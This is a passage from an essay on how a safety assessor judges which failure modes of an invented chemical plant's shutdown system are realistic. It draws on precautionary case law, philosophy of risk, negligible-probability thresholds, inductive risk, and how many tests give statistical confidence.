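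This comes close to Rescher's distinction, but the court's rule limits when an authority may restrict a product, whereas the assessor has to decide whether to approve a system. If she adopted the rule unchanged, she would presume the shutdown system safe until data suggested otherwise. An operator who had run no tests during start-up would then benefit from having no data.

The court partly guarded against this. It required the authorities to obtain a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed, and to rely on excellent, independent and transparent advice. But it let them act before a full assessment was possible. In *Alpharma v Council* (2002), a case about another antibiotic decided the same day, the court said it would judge such decisions by the facts that "were or should have been available" at the time. An assessor using this standard could not excuse herself for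 missing a fault that an ordinary inspection would have revealed.

Later law bears more directly on approval. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Case Law* (2024) that, under the rules for pesticides and similar products, authorities cannot require proof that no risk exists before relaxing a precaution, since such proof is impossible. They also may not impose a restriction based on mere supposition.

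In the Pfizer judgment, the court let the political authorities choose the level of risk that society should not accept, and allowed them to consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm would be. Because the science was complex and specialists disagreed, the court asked only whether the authorities had made a manifest error or plainly exceeded their powers, and did not itself decide how dangerous virginiamycin was. The judgment therefore shows that officials could reasonably treat the risk as real, not that everyone had to.

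### Six possible errors in the shutdown system

The table applies these ideas to invented facts about the plant. Pressures are in bars, and one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure at sea level.

| Possible error | What the assessor knows | Verdict | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed valve sticks open | Inspectors found resin on its stem | Realistic | Resin can make a valve stick, and this valve has some on it |
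| One power failure stops both controllers | The wiring diagram shows a shared supply | Realistic | The safety case relies on one controller working when the other fails |
| The sensor cannot read high enough | The plant raised its pressure limit to 32 bars; the original sensor reads only up to 30, and nobody recorded replacing it | Realistic until someone checks the sensor | With the old sensor, the controllers would never detect that the pressure had passed the limit |
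| The system fails during start-up | Engineers ran every test during steady operation | Realistic | Pressure can run out of control during start-up, and the tests do not cover it |
| Someone sabotages the controllers | The plant has had no threats or break-ins; the controllers stand in a locked room and have no network connection | Merely logical for now | Nothing at this plant points to sabotage, though a threat or a network connection would |
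| The laws of nature stop holding | Nothing that bears on it | Merely logical | It counts equally against every system, and no inspection could settle it |

The shared power supply matters because engineers often rely on a backup to reach a very low failure probability. If each controller failed on 1 demand in 100 and the failures were independent, both would fail together on 1 demand in 10,000. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, explains that engineers cannot multiply the figures this way for systems such as nuclear shutdown. A demand that defeats one channel is probably a difficult one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too, and it is not feasible to measure how much more. A shared supply makes joint failure more likely still. If it were dead on 1 demand in 500, the whole system would fail at least that often and miss its limit of 1 in 1,000.

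The error about the sensor is realistic because the records give a reason to suspect it, even if the most likely explanation is that someone fitted a new sensor and forgot to record it. An engineer could check in a minute by reading the sensor's label. If the label shows the new model, the assessor can rule out the error.

The four approaches disagree about the start-up failure. On a strict reading of Rescher's test, the assessor could dismiss it, because nothing suggests a fault. On the relevant-alternatives theory, her evidence has to rule it out, and Bloomfield and Rushby would count the missing tests as an undercutting defeater. Under the European rule, there are no data to support the suspicion, although a thorough assessment would have sought some. The verdict in the table modestly extends Rescher's test by treating a definite gap in the evidence as a reason specific to the case. The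 lack of start-up tests is specific in this sense because it is a gap only some plants have, unlike the general incompleteness of evidence.

The verdict on sabotage is the least secure of the six. People do sabotage industrial plants, and a competent saboteur would hide the signs, so finding none is only weak evidence against sabotage. The verdict would be different in a country at war. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion, the assessor should still record that she considered sabotage and why she set it aside, so that anyone who later connects the controllers to a network can see that the reason no longer holds.

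### Hazards nobody has thought of

The table has no row for a fault that nobody has imagined. Engineers use systematic methods to make such faults rarer. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they ask how each part of a design could fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study, they ask what would happen if each flow, temperature or pressure were higher or lower than intended. Like Kaas and Habli, Rushby connects knowledge with reliable methods, but he sees no way to prove that engineers have found every hazard.

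His example from aviation is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines while flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. The crew found that some of the fuel tanks were critically low, declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. The aircraft had two fuel computers, each a self-checking pair with its own backup, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. Both reported faults. The system selected the one that could no longer send anything, treating it as the healthier, and kept the backups switched off because the two computers had not both failed.

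Rushby presents this software as correct in that it met its specification. He also reports that flawed requirements, rather than failures to implement them, were the root cause of every aircraft incident due to software up to his 2013 talk, though he allows that other industries may differ. An engineer who takes test cases only from the specification will probably miss such a fault, because the tests and the software leave out the same situation.

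The assessor also cannot measure what she has overlooked by counting what she has found. Rushby describes a proposed measure called Baconian probability, the number of doubts eliminated divided by the number considered. An assessor who considers 20 doubts and eliminates 18 scores 0.9. If she adds 80 trivial doubts and eliminates them all, her score rises to 0.98, while a colleague who thinks of only three doubts and eliminates them all scores 1. The measure leaves out any hazard that nobody has considered. Rushby would prefer assessors to estimate a genuine probability that they have identified every defeater, but he expects that making this practical would take considerable research.

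Unimagined hazards cause accidents, unlike the sceptic's deceiving demon, but Rescher's test seems to class them as merely logical possibilities too. Nobody can point to a fact that suggests a particular unimagined hazard, and the remark that there may be something we haven't thought of applies to every machine. The assessor therefore needs some way to decide when to take that remark seriously.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls arguments of this kind mere possibility arguments, because they draw a conclusion about what to do from the bare fact that something could happen. He does not think they are always bad. In his example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head for fun and is about to pull the trigger when someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it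 is, but he would be reasonable to heed the warning.

Rescher could reply that the visitor may know that the pistol is empty and still be wise to put it down, since nothing is lost by doing so. This reply is harder to defend in a variant of the example from Hansson (2004), *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. Hansson imagines that he has carefully checked a revolver and says he knows it is unloaded. If someone then points it at his head and asks whether she may pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse and explain that he is not certain after all. In Hansson's view, people have to treat many uncertain beliefs as certain because nobody can keep every uncertainty in mind, but they do so provisionally and may stop when more is at stake.

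An assessor cannot reopen every question in this way, because there is no limit to the number of mere possibility arguments anyone can construct. As Hansson notes, almost any action could start a conflict that leads to war. He therefore separates possibilities specific to the matter under discussion from those that accompany everything people do. He first asks whether the argument applies equally to other technologies. The worry that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor, for instance, applies to any new technology that improves people's lives. He also asks whether the same technology could just as plausibly have an equally important opposite effect.

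Suppose the plant is considering replacing an old electromechanical relay with a digital controller, and an engineer objects that the controller might contain a fault nobody has imagined. The relay might contain one too, and the controller might detect dangerous rises in pressure that the relay would miss. The objection is a reason to keep the relay only if unimagined faults are more plausible in the controller than in the relay.

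Hansson designed these tests for choosing between courses of action, so an assessor who judges one system against a fixed limit has to use them with care. A possibility that affects two options equally gives no reason to prefer either, but it still adds to the failure probability of each. If unimagined faults alone made both the relay and the controller fail on 1 demand in 500, neither would meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. The operators could also leave the reactor shut down, so that nobody depended on either device. The assessor therefore cannot dismiss unimagined faults just because every shutdown system may have some.

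### Whether novelty is a reason for doubt

Hansson also names features that make a vague possibility more serious: novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems that are in balance. *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson 2011) makes them one step of a procedure for assessing mere possibility arguments. They can help an assessor with unimagined hazards, but for different reasons.

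An error is worse if its effects can spread without limit. One chemical plant may make a solvent that evaporates within hours, and another a poison that would stay in a river for decades. An overlooked fault is no more likely in the second plant, but it would do more harm. The assessor should consider that harm when she decides how improbable an error must be before she may ignore it.

The assessor is more likely to have overlooked something if the design is new. People discover many faults only when a system is in use, so a design with little service behind it probably has more left to find. Records can make this argument much stronger. Suppose operators of a new make of controller have found 6 faults that were on nobody's list in 40 units over two years, while operators of the old relay found 1 in 400 units over the same time. The new make has produced unlisted faults at 60 times the rate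 per unit of the old relay, which gives the assessor a reason to expect more of them from this controller, even though nobody can say what they will be.

Interfering with a complex system can create more untraced ways for a fault to arise and let its effects spread further. For example, suddenly closing the feed valve might disturb the pressure in a neighbouring unit.

So a system's novelty can be a case-specific reason for doubt, if "specific to the case" covers facts about the class the system belongs to. New controllers of one make are a far narrower class than all human beliefs, and a doubt based on that class's record does not count equally against every system. Without records, the reason is weaker, but it still distinguishes an untried controller from a relay that has worked for thirty years in the same conditions.

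Nearly everything is new in some respect, however, and an assessor who rejected every novelty would also reject improvements in safety. New paint on the controller's housing gives her no reason for concern, but a new way of processing the sensor's signal does, because that signal determines when the controller acts. She also has to compare the new controller's possible surprises with the old relay's known faults. Even an old relay can behave unexpectedly if the plant moves it to a reactor with a different chemistry.

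The assessor can deal with resin by having the valve cleaned and tested. The new controller may have faults that nobody has described, and she cannot order an inspection for those. She can ask the plant to keep the relay working alongside the controller, on a separate power supply, and to run smaller quantities through the reactor at first. She can also collect reports from other plants, which matter a good deal here because a reactor whose pressure passes the limit once a year will produce only ten real demands in ten years.

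To choose among such measures, she could use hypothetical retrospection, the last step of Hansson's 2011 procedure. The aim is to find a course of action that will be defensible in retrospect. She might imagine that the new controller has failed through a fault nobody had listed, and ask whether she could defend having approved it. Her approval would be much easier to defend if the relay had stayed in place as a backup. She should also imagine that she had refused the controller and the old relay had then failed in a way that everyone at the plant already knew about.

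## Deciding when a possibility is improbable enough to set aside

The assessor cannot dismiss an earthquake the way she dismissed the meteorite, because the plant stands in a region with a record of earthquakes. Suppose geologists estimate a 1 in 1 million chance that an earthquake will have jammed the feed valve on any given demand. Most assessors would still want to leave an error this improbable out of their calculations. To do that, they need a negligibility threshold, below which they treat a probability as zero.

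### Treating a small probability as zero

Rescher discussed such thresholds in *Risk* (1983) and again in a 2006 book on presumption. People often compare courses of action by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Rescher held that they may sometimes treat a very small probability as zero in such a comparison.

He meant the proposal for practical planning, when people need an answer, and not for purely theoretical questions, where the worst that can happen is a mistaken belief. He also classed the dismissal as a presumption, which people accept provisionally and give up if they find evidence against it. An assessor who enters the earthquake's probability as zero has therefore decided to plan without earthquakes, not discovered that they cannot harm the valve. If a survey found an active fault under the plant, she would have to think again.

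The idea is much older than Rescher. In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote, in a translation given in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". He was trying to solve a puzzle about a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. In one version the prize is 2 ducats if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds 1 ducat to the game's expected value, so the total is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play.

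Later writers proposed thresholds below which a probability could be ignored. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men did not worry about it. A player who adopts Buffon's threshold ignores every toss after the thirteenth and values the game at about 13 ducats. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, according to a summary of Kosonen's work on tiny probabilities. In 1943 the mathematician Émile Borel suggested 1 in 1 million for the affairs of an individual, and far smaller probabilities for events on the scale of the earth or the universe. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who revived Bernoulli's proposal in 2019, considers the threshold "subjective within reason".

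Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes a case that makes it attractive to ignore probabilities below some threshold. A stranger demands his wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike that would kill billions of people. Smith does not believe him, but suppose there is a 1 in 1 billion chance that the threat is real. Keeping the wallet would result in several expected deaths, so someone who simply followed expected value would hand it over. If the chance that the threat is real falls below the threshold, Smith can ignore it and keep the wallet.

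### Thresholds in regulation

Regulators call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore. The term comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. In *Why De Minimis?*, the legal scholar Adler (2007) collected many *de minimis* thresholds from American practice. They look alike but apply to different quantities.

| Use | Threshold | Probability of what |
|---|---|---|
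| Cancer-causing air pollutants | 1 in 1 million over a lifetime | Added cancer risk to the most exposed person |
| Some cancer-causing food additives | 1 in 1 million over a lifetime | Added cancer risk to a consumer at the 90th percentile |
| Nuclear reactors | About 1 in 2 million a year | An average person nearby dying promptly from an accident |
| Many levees | 1 in 100 a year | A flood larger than the levee has to hold back |
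| Typical building codes for earthquakes | 1 in 475 a year | An earthquake stronger than the building has to withstand |

The period a probability covers matters as much as its size. If floods in different years are independent, a town behind one of these levees has about a 26% chance of a larger flood within 30 years. Over 50 years, a building has about a 10% chance of being shaken by an earthquake stronger than its code provides for. The size of the population matters too. If 100 million people each had an added lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1 million, about 100 of them would get cancer as a result.

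Adler argues that a perfectly rational and conscientious official would not use any of these thresholds. In an expected-value calculation, a harm that is half as probable gets half the weight, and the weight never drops suddenly to zero. He reaches the same sceptical conclusion about several other moral theories. Real officials, though, have limited time and attention. An analyst cannot consider every possible model of how a poison affects the body, so she has to leave out the improbable ones. Adler therefore allows that thresholds may be justified as shortcuts, but adds that nobody has explained how to tell which shortcuts are accurate enough for the effort they save.

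### Splitting a hazard and repeating a risk

Suppose an engineer lists 1,000 separate routes by which the shutdown system could fail, each with a chance of 1 in 1 million per demand. If the plant's rules let her ignore any hazard below 1 in 100,000, she can cross off every route. Yet together the routes give a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000, which is the most the rules allow. If she had described them as a single hazard, she would have had to count it.

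Smith gives an example of the same difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. He wants to drill into a wall, and 1 in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in its walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. If he may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1 in 15,000, he may ignore blue asbestos and brown asbestos separately, at 1 in 20,000 each, but he may not ignore the 1 in 10,000 possibility that the wall contains one or the other.

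Someone who ignores outcomes below a probability threshold cannot always use the most detailed description of each outcome. Drilling could release millions of slightly different mixtures of plaster, wood and concrete, each with a probability below the threshold, so he would ignore everything that could happen. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The player can lose at most a dollar and will probably win a great deal, but no single result is probable enough to count.

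One remedy, called tail discounting, is to rank the results from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends of the ranking, up to a fixed total probability. Blue and brown asbestos occupy the same place in this ranking, so Smith has to count them together. But Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that every precise method of ignoring small probabilities fails in one of two ways. Under some methods, a tiny chance of an enormous prize still outweighs everything else. Others lead to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

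Cibinel's dilemma arises when there is no limit to how good or bad a result can be. A reactor accident can harm only so many people, so an assessor does not need a threshold to protect her calculations from infinite stakes. She needs one to save time, and for that purpose she can limit the total probability of everything she leaves out. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter in a volume from the US National Academies, recommends that a definition of negligible risk allow for multiple sources. The plant's limit might be 1 in 10,000 per demand. The earthquake would use 1% of that, while the engineer's 1,000 routes would add up to ten times the limit.

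Repetition can make an improbable failure likely. If each valve of a given type has a 1 in 1 million chance of failing on each demand, the chance of at least one failure across 1 million independent demands is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Shrader-Frechette's *Risk Evaluation and the Probability-Threshold Position* (1985) gives the example of a nuclear core melt, which an official American study had estimated at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year. For 150 reactors running for 30 years, the chance of at least one core melt is about 1 in 4.

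Both figures are correct answers to different questions. The owner of one reactor may reasonably care most about the annual figure, but a regulator who licenses all 150 has to consider the larger one. A budget for neglected risks therefore has to specify how many systems and what period it covers.

Even so, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that people who use a threshold will either ignore risks that matter, including the certain death of a person, or find that they lack the information and mental capacity to apply it. If a chemical were certain to kill exactly one of 10 million people, each person's risk would be only 1 in 10 million. Someone who added up every risk would notice the death, but nobody can add up every risk in the world. An assessor has an easier task, because she only has to add up the probabilities of the listed ways one system can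 fail.

### Ignoring a harm that costs nothing to avoid

Suppose two playground paints are identical except that one carries a tiny added risk of cancer. An official who treats that risk as zero has to call the paints equally good, even though the safer one is never worse and is better in the rare case where the other would have caused a cancer. Lundgren and Stefánsson use such a case to argue against thresholds, and *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* develops it further.

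Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that people who give an event a probability of zero will not take any bet on it. Similarly, an assessor who treats the earthquake as impossible will see no reason to spend anything on protection from it. If a runaway reaction would do £2 billion of harm and the system faces one demand a year, a 1 in 1 million chance of failure costs £2,000 a year on average, or £40,000 over 20 years. If a £500 bracket would stop an earthquake from jamming the valve, the plant should buy it.

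These examples count against treating a small probability as zero for every purpose, but not against using a threshold to decide which errors deserve a long investigation. The assessor can recommend the bracket without commissioning a two-year seismic study.

Smith raises a further problem, unrelated to adding up. He would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, though he might kill somebody on the way. But he would not risk an innocent person's life in a lottery to get the same painkillers, even if it had so many tickets that a death was less likely than on the drive. He explains the difference by how abnormal each death would be. A short drive kills someone only if something goes badly wrong, such as the brakes failing, whereas drawing the fatal ticket is as normal as drawing any other.

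Many engineers would probably share this reaction. Few would approve a controller whose program ignored a high-pressure signal whenever a random number generator produced one particular number out of 10 million, although they accept valves that are far more likely to fail. This may only be because they could remove the random number generator at no cost. In any case, Smith's account would be a poor substitute for failure probabilities in assessing safety equipment, because a jammed valve is an abnormal event that calls for an explanation whether it happens on 1 demand in 100 or 1 in 1 million.

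### How bad a mistake would be

A fixed threshold does not account for what would happen if the neglected event occurred. Shrader-Frechette (1985), in *Technological risk and small probabilities*, examined the view that society should ignore any risk with an average annual probability of death below 1 in 1 million. She concluded that most of its defenders' errors come from assuming that probability alone can show that a risk is acceptable. She would instead weigh risks, costs and benefits by ethical criteria.

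The same consideration applies to every conclusion that people accept on imperfect evidence, as Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough, and in Rudner's view that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

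Rudner applied this to statistics as well. He quoted a textbook that called the usual levels of significance, such as 5% and 1%, customary figures with no rigid theoretical justification. So when the people running a plant require 95% confidence in its shutdown system, they have judged how often they are willing to be wrong, whether or not they thought of it that way.

In *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk?*, Henschen sets out Rudner's argument as a series of premises. The first is that scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956) rejected that premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to act on that probability.

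His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If a scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is free of active virus, her verdict will be wrong for one of them. If she adopts the doctor's strict standard for everyone, the vet will throw away vaccine that he ought to use. If she reports a probability, each of them can weigh it against what is at stake.

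Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98, so she has still had to decide that her evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that accepting this hypothesis was no more her job than accepting any other. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

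Jeffrey's argument is strongest against accepting a hypothesis for all purposes at once, but the assessor has to approve or reject one system for one use. Jeffrey allowed that a scientist might decide separately for each use. Still, his view suggests a sensible division of labour, in which test engineers report a failure probability and the people answerable for the plant decide whether it is low enough.

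The engineers still have to make some value judgements. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering the format in which they have to report their results. An engineer whose report form offers only "low", "medium" and "high" has to choose a word for a borderline result. If the valve closes in one test but takes twice as long as usual, she has to decide whether to record a failure. She may reasonably be stricter in both cases if the system protects a town.

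### Whether the stakes change what people know

Some philosophers go further than Rudner, holding that the stakes affect whether a person knows something as well as whether she should act on it. Jason Stanley defended this view in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005). In one of his examples, a woman remembers that her bank was open on a recent Saturday and plans to pay in a cheque this Saturday. If little depends on paying it in that day, she seems to know that the bank will be open. If a closed bank would make her miss an important payment, she seems not to know, although her memory is just as good.

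This fits the idea that people are entitled to rely on what they know. If the assessor knew that the valve would close, it would be odd to tell her not to rely on its closing. But the view has strange consequences. Suppose the plant replaces the toxic chemical in the reactor with a harmless one that behaves identically. The assessor might then come to know that the valve will close without learning anything new about the valve.

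Other philosophers explain the bank example without making knowledge depend on the stakes. Keith DeRose, who introduced an earlier version of it in 1992, thinks the standards for using the word "know" rise in some conversations. A more traditional view is that the woman knows in both cases but should check anyway when an error would have serious consequences. Under all three views, the assessor can demand more evidence when a mistake would be disastrous, so she does not have to settle this dispute.

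### A threshold from benefits and losses

A simple calculation shows how the stakes can determine a threshold. Let p be the probability that the shutdown system fails on the next demand. If the assessor approves the system and it works, the plant and its customers gain a benefit, B. If she approves it and it fails, the result is a loss, L. If she rejects it, nothing is gained or lost. The expected value of approval is therefore

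(1 − p)B − pL

Approval is better than rejection when this is greater than zero, which means that pL must be less than (1 − p)B. Rearranging gives

p < B ÷ (B + L)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* gives a more general form of the same rule. People should act as if a danger exists when the probability of wrongly ignoring it, times the resulting loss, is greater than the probability of a false alarm times the loss from a false alarm.

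If L is 1,000 times B, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, very close to the 1 in 1,000 limit in the plant's rules. With one demand a year, that ratio would hold if a year of production were worth £2 million and a runaway did £2 billion of harm. If the pressure passed its limit every week, the benefit between demands would be only 1/52 of the annual figure. The threshold would then be about 1 in 52,000, and a system that just met the 1 in 1,000 limit would be far from good enough.

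Usually the assessor does not know p exactly. For a decision about a single demand, she should use the average of the values she thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she is 90% sure that the system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a defect makes it fail on 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 917, which is worse than the 1 in 1,000 the rules allow, so she should reject the system even though it is probably ten times better than required. Requiring a level of confidence is another way to guard against the possibility of such a defect.

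The formula also gives a better way to decide which errors are negligible. Suppose the errors the assessor has already counted make the system fail on 1 demand in 2,000. With a threshold of 1 in 1,001, the uncounted errors can add about another 1 in 2,000 before she should reject the system. The earthquake, at 1 in 1 million, could be almost 500 times as probable without changing her verdict, so she can leave it out, provided that all the errors she leaves out add up to less than that margin. But if the loss were 1 million times the benefit, the threshold would be 1 in 1,000,001, and the earthquake alone would be enough for her to reject the system.

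The calculation depends on expected value, which many people reject as a complete guide to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. On average the second kills half as many people, so someone who follows expected value must prefer it. Someone who thinks a disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths may prefer the first. She could allow for this by using a larger L, but L would then depend on her attitude to disasters as well as the number of deaths.

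Fairness also matters, because the people who receive B are often not the people who suffer L. The plant's owners may gain most of the £2 million while the families next door bear most of the danger. Adding up the gains and losses does not show that the neighbours have any reason to accept the arrangement.

Someone who distrusts all these figures might compare only the worst result of each choice. The worst result of approval is a runaway reaction, and the worst result of rejection is a lost benefit, so she would reject any shutdown system whose failure could do more harm than its approval could do good, however many tests it had passed. Jeffrey called a related rule, which minimises the largest expected loss, a counsel of extreme pessimism, though he thought it was sometimes appropriate.

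### Whether facts alone can fix the threshold

Several people have tried to base the threshold on the risks people already live with. Buffon looked at a danger that healthy men ignored. Smith reports a modern version, in which officials compare a new risk with similar everyday risks. The nuclear reactor goal in Adler's list works this way, since it limits the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to a tenth of 1% of the risk from other accidents. Critics reply that everyday risks vary from place to place and that people do not always ignore them. Also, no accident statistic shows that the right fraction is a tenth of 1% rather than 1%.

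Shrader-Frechette preferred an earlier scheme by the engineer David Okrent and his colleagues, who set the highest acceptable annual risk of death by how much society needed a technology. They allowed 1 in 10,000 for an essential technology, 1 in 100,000 for a beneficial one and 1 in 1 million for a peripheral one. The scheme at least contains a reason for its thresholds, but someone still has to decide whether the reactor's product is essential. On Smith's account in terms of abnormality, someone similarly has to decide how abnormal an event must be before people may ignore it.

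So whether a possibility is "realistic" depends partly on values. Whether there is resin on the valve and whether resin makes such valves stick are matters of fact. Geologists can estimate the chance of an earthquake without asking what the reactor makes, though they must decide how much evidence their estimate needs. But an assessor who sets the earthquake aside as too improbable to matter relies on a comparison between the harm it could do and the good of running the plant.

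## Working out how many tests are enough

The people running the plant first set a limit on the failure rate by weighing the harm of a failure against the good of production. The assessor can then answer part of their own question exactly, by calculating how many tests in a row the shutdown system has to pass. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 demands, the system has to pass 2,995 tests for 95% confidence and 4,603 for 99%.

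### Counting tests without a failure

A bad system can pass a run of tests by luck, so the assessor wants a run long enough to make that unlikely. Suppose the system fails on each demand with probability p, and no test affects the result of any other. The system then has a 1 − p chance of passing one test, a (1 − p)^2 chance of passing two and a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n. Let α be the largest chance the assessor will tolerate that a system right at the limit gets through. At 95% confidence, α is 5%. She needs the smallest n for which

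(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln α ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and α = 0.05 the right-hand side is about 2,994.2, so she needs 2,995 tests. A system worse than the limit has an even smaller chance of passing them all, so the same number is enough for that system too.

When p is small, n is roughly 3 ÷ p at 95% confidence and 4.6 ÷ p at 99%. Going from 95% to 99% confidence therefore takes only about 50% more tests, whereas a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many.

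This plan often rejects good systems. A system that fails on 1 demand in 2,000 is twice as good as the rules require, but has only about a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. Even a system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 would be rejected about a quarter of the time. Any such plan risks both accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one, and requiring 2,995 passes limits only the first risk. To limit the second as well, the assessor has to allow a few failures and run more tests.

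### When a test fails

Suppose the valve sticks on test 1,800. Under a plan that allows no failures, the assessor rejects the system. She could instead have chosen a plan that allows one. The chance that a system at the limit has at most one failure in n tests is

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1)

She needs 4,742 tests to keep this at or below 5%, which is 1,747 more than before. Allowing two failures raises the total to about 6,300.

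She has to choose the plan before testing starts. Suppose she sets out to run 2,995 tests without a failure, but extends the run to 4,742 if she sees one failure. A system at the limit could then be accepted either by passing the first 2,995 tests or by failing one of them and passing the next 1,747. The probability of one or the other is about 7.6%, so she can no longer claim 95% confidence.

If the engineers repair the valve and carry on, they are testing a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair to a program can make it worse by any amount. They see no way to become confident in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. So after a change to the control program, the cautious course is to restart the count of tests from zero. Cleaning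 resin off a valve stem is a simpler repair, and it leaves the controllers unchanged, so the earlier tests would still be good evidence about them.

### Starting from a stated belief

To get the probability that this particular system meets its limit, and not just a confidence level, an assessor has to start with a prior, meaning how probable she thought each possible value of the system's failure probability was before the tests. Bayes's theorem then combines the prior with the test results to give an updated probability. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach because it gives a probability for the event people care about.

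If she starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, she needs 2,994 tests without a failure to be 95% sure that the system meets its limit, one fewer than before. With one failure, she needs 4,741 tests in all. Under this method, it does not matter whether she planned the longer run or extended it after the failure, because her intentions do not change how probable the observed results were for any given p.

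Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks this is a serious fault. In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (2004), she argues that one has to know how often a procedure would give such a favourable result if the hypothesis were false. The two schools have debated this for decades. In licensing there is a practical reason to side with Mayo, since an operator with money at stake could otherwise keep testing until the figures happened to look good.

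The prior can also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. The assessor described earlier was 90% sure that her system failed on 1 demand in 10,000 and thought there was a 10% chance that a defect made it fail on 1 in 100. After 76 tests without a failure, she can be 95% sure that the defect is absent. If the defect would instead make the system fail on 1 demand in 500, she needs 393. She avoids thousands of tests only because she ruled out every other failure probability before testing began, so readers of her report need to know what she assumed and why.

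Littlewood and Strigini give the extreme case of someone who wants even odds that a program will run for at least a million hours before failing, but is willing to test it for only a thousand hours. To reach that conclusion, the person essentially has to believe it before testing. Littlewood and Strigini allow such strong prior beliefs if they have a scientific basis.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, suggest a more cautious way to use partial confidence. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000, but will not guess how bad it is if she is wrong. They assume the worst about the remaining 20%. After n demands without an accident, the worst case is a failure probability of roughly 1 in n, because a much worse system would probably have failed already and a much better one would add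 little risk. On their calculation, she needs 1,000 demands without an accident before she can say that the average failure probability, weighted by her beliefs, is no more than 1 in 10,000, which is still ten times the figure in the original claim.

### What the tests cannot supply

Both methods need information from outside the tests before they can start. The table shows what information the assessor has to supply and whether the realistic standard can help her find it.

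| What she needs | Where she gets it | Help from the realistic standard |
|---|---|---|
| The limit, p | A comparison of the harm from a failure with the benefits of running the plant | None |
| The confidence level, or a prior | A decision about how often to risk approving a bad system, or earlier evidence | None for the confidence level; some for the prior |
| Independent tests | Knowledge of how one test could affect the next | Some: she looks for reasons to expect a link |
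| Tests that resemble real demands | Records of when and how the pressure has passed its limit | Some: she looks for conditions that the tests have missed |
| A correct verdict on each test | Instruments, and a rule for what counts as a failure | Some: she checks any instrument she has reason to doubt |

Repeated tests can easily fail to be independent. Suppose engineers open and close the valve 2,995 times in three weeks. The first few movements may loosen any resin on the stem, so the later tests provide little evidence about a valve that has stood still for a year. If the tests came in batches of ten and all ten in a batch always had the same result, 2,995 passes would amount to about 300 independent ones. The assessor could then put an upper bound of only about 1 in 100 on the failure probability.

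The tests also have to resemble real demands. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another. An operating system's reliability, for example, differs greatly from one site to the next.

The realistic standard therefore cannot give the assessor a number of tests, because the resin gives her no specific reason to choose 1 in 1,000 or 95%. The standard can still help her judge whether the tests she counts are the right ones. The resin is a specific reason to leave long gaps between some of the tests, and the records of past demands show which conditions to reproduce.

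### Tests that could have found the fault

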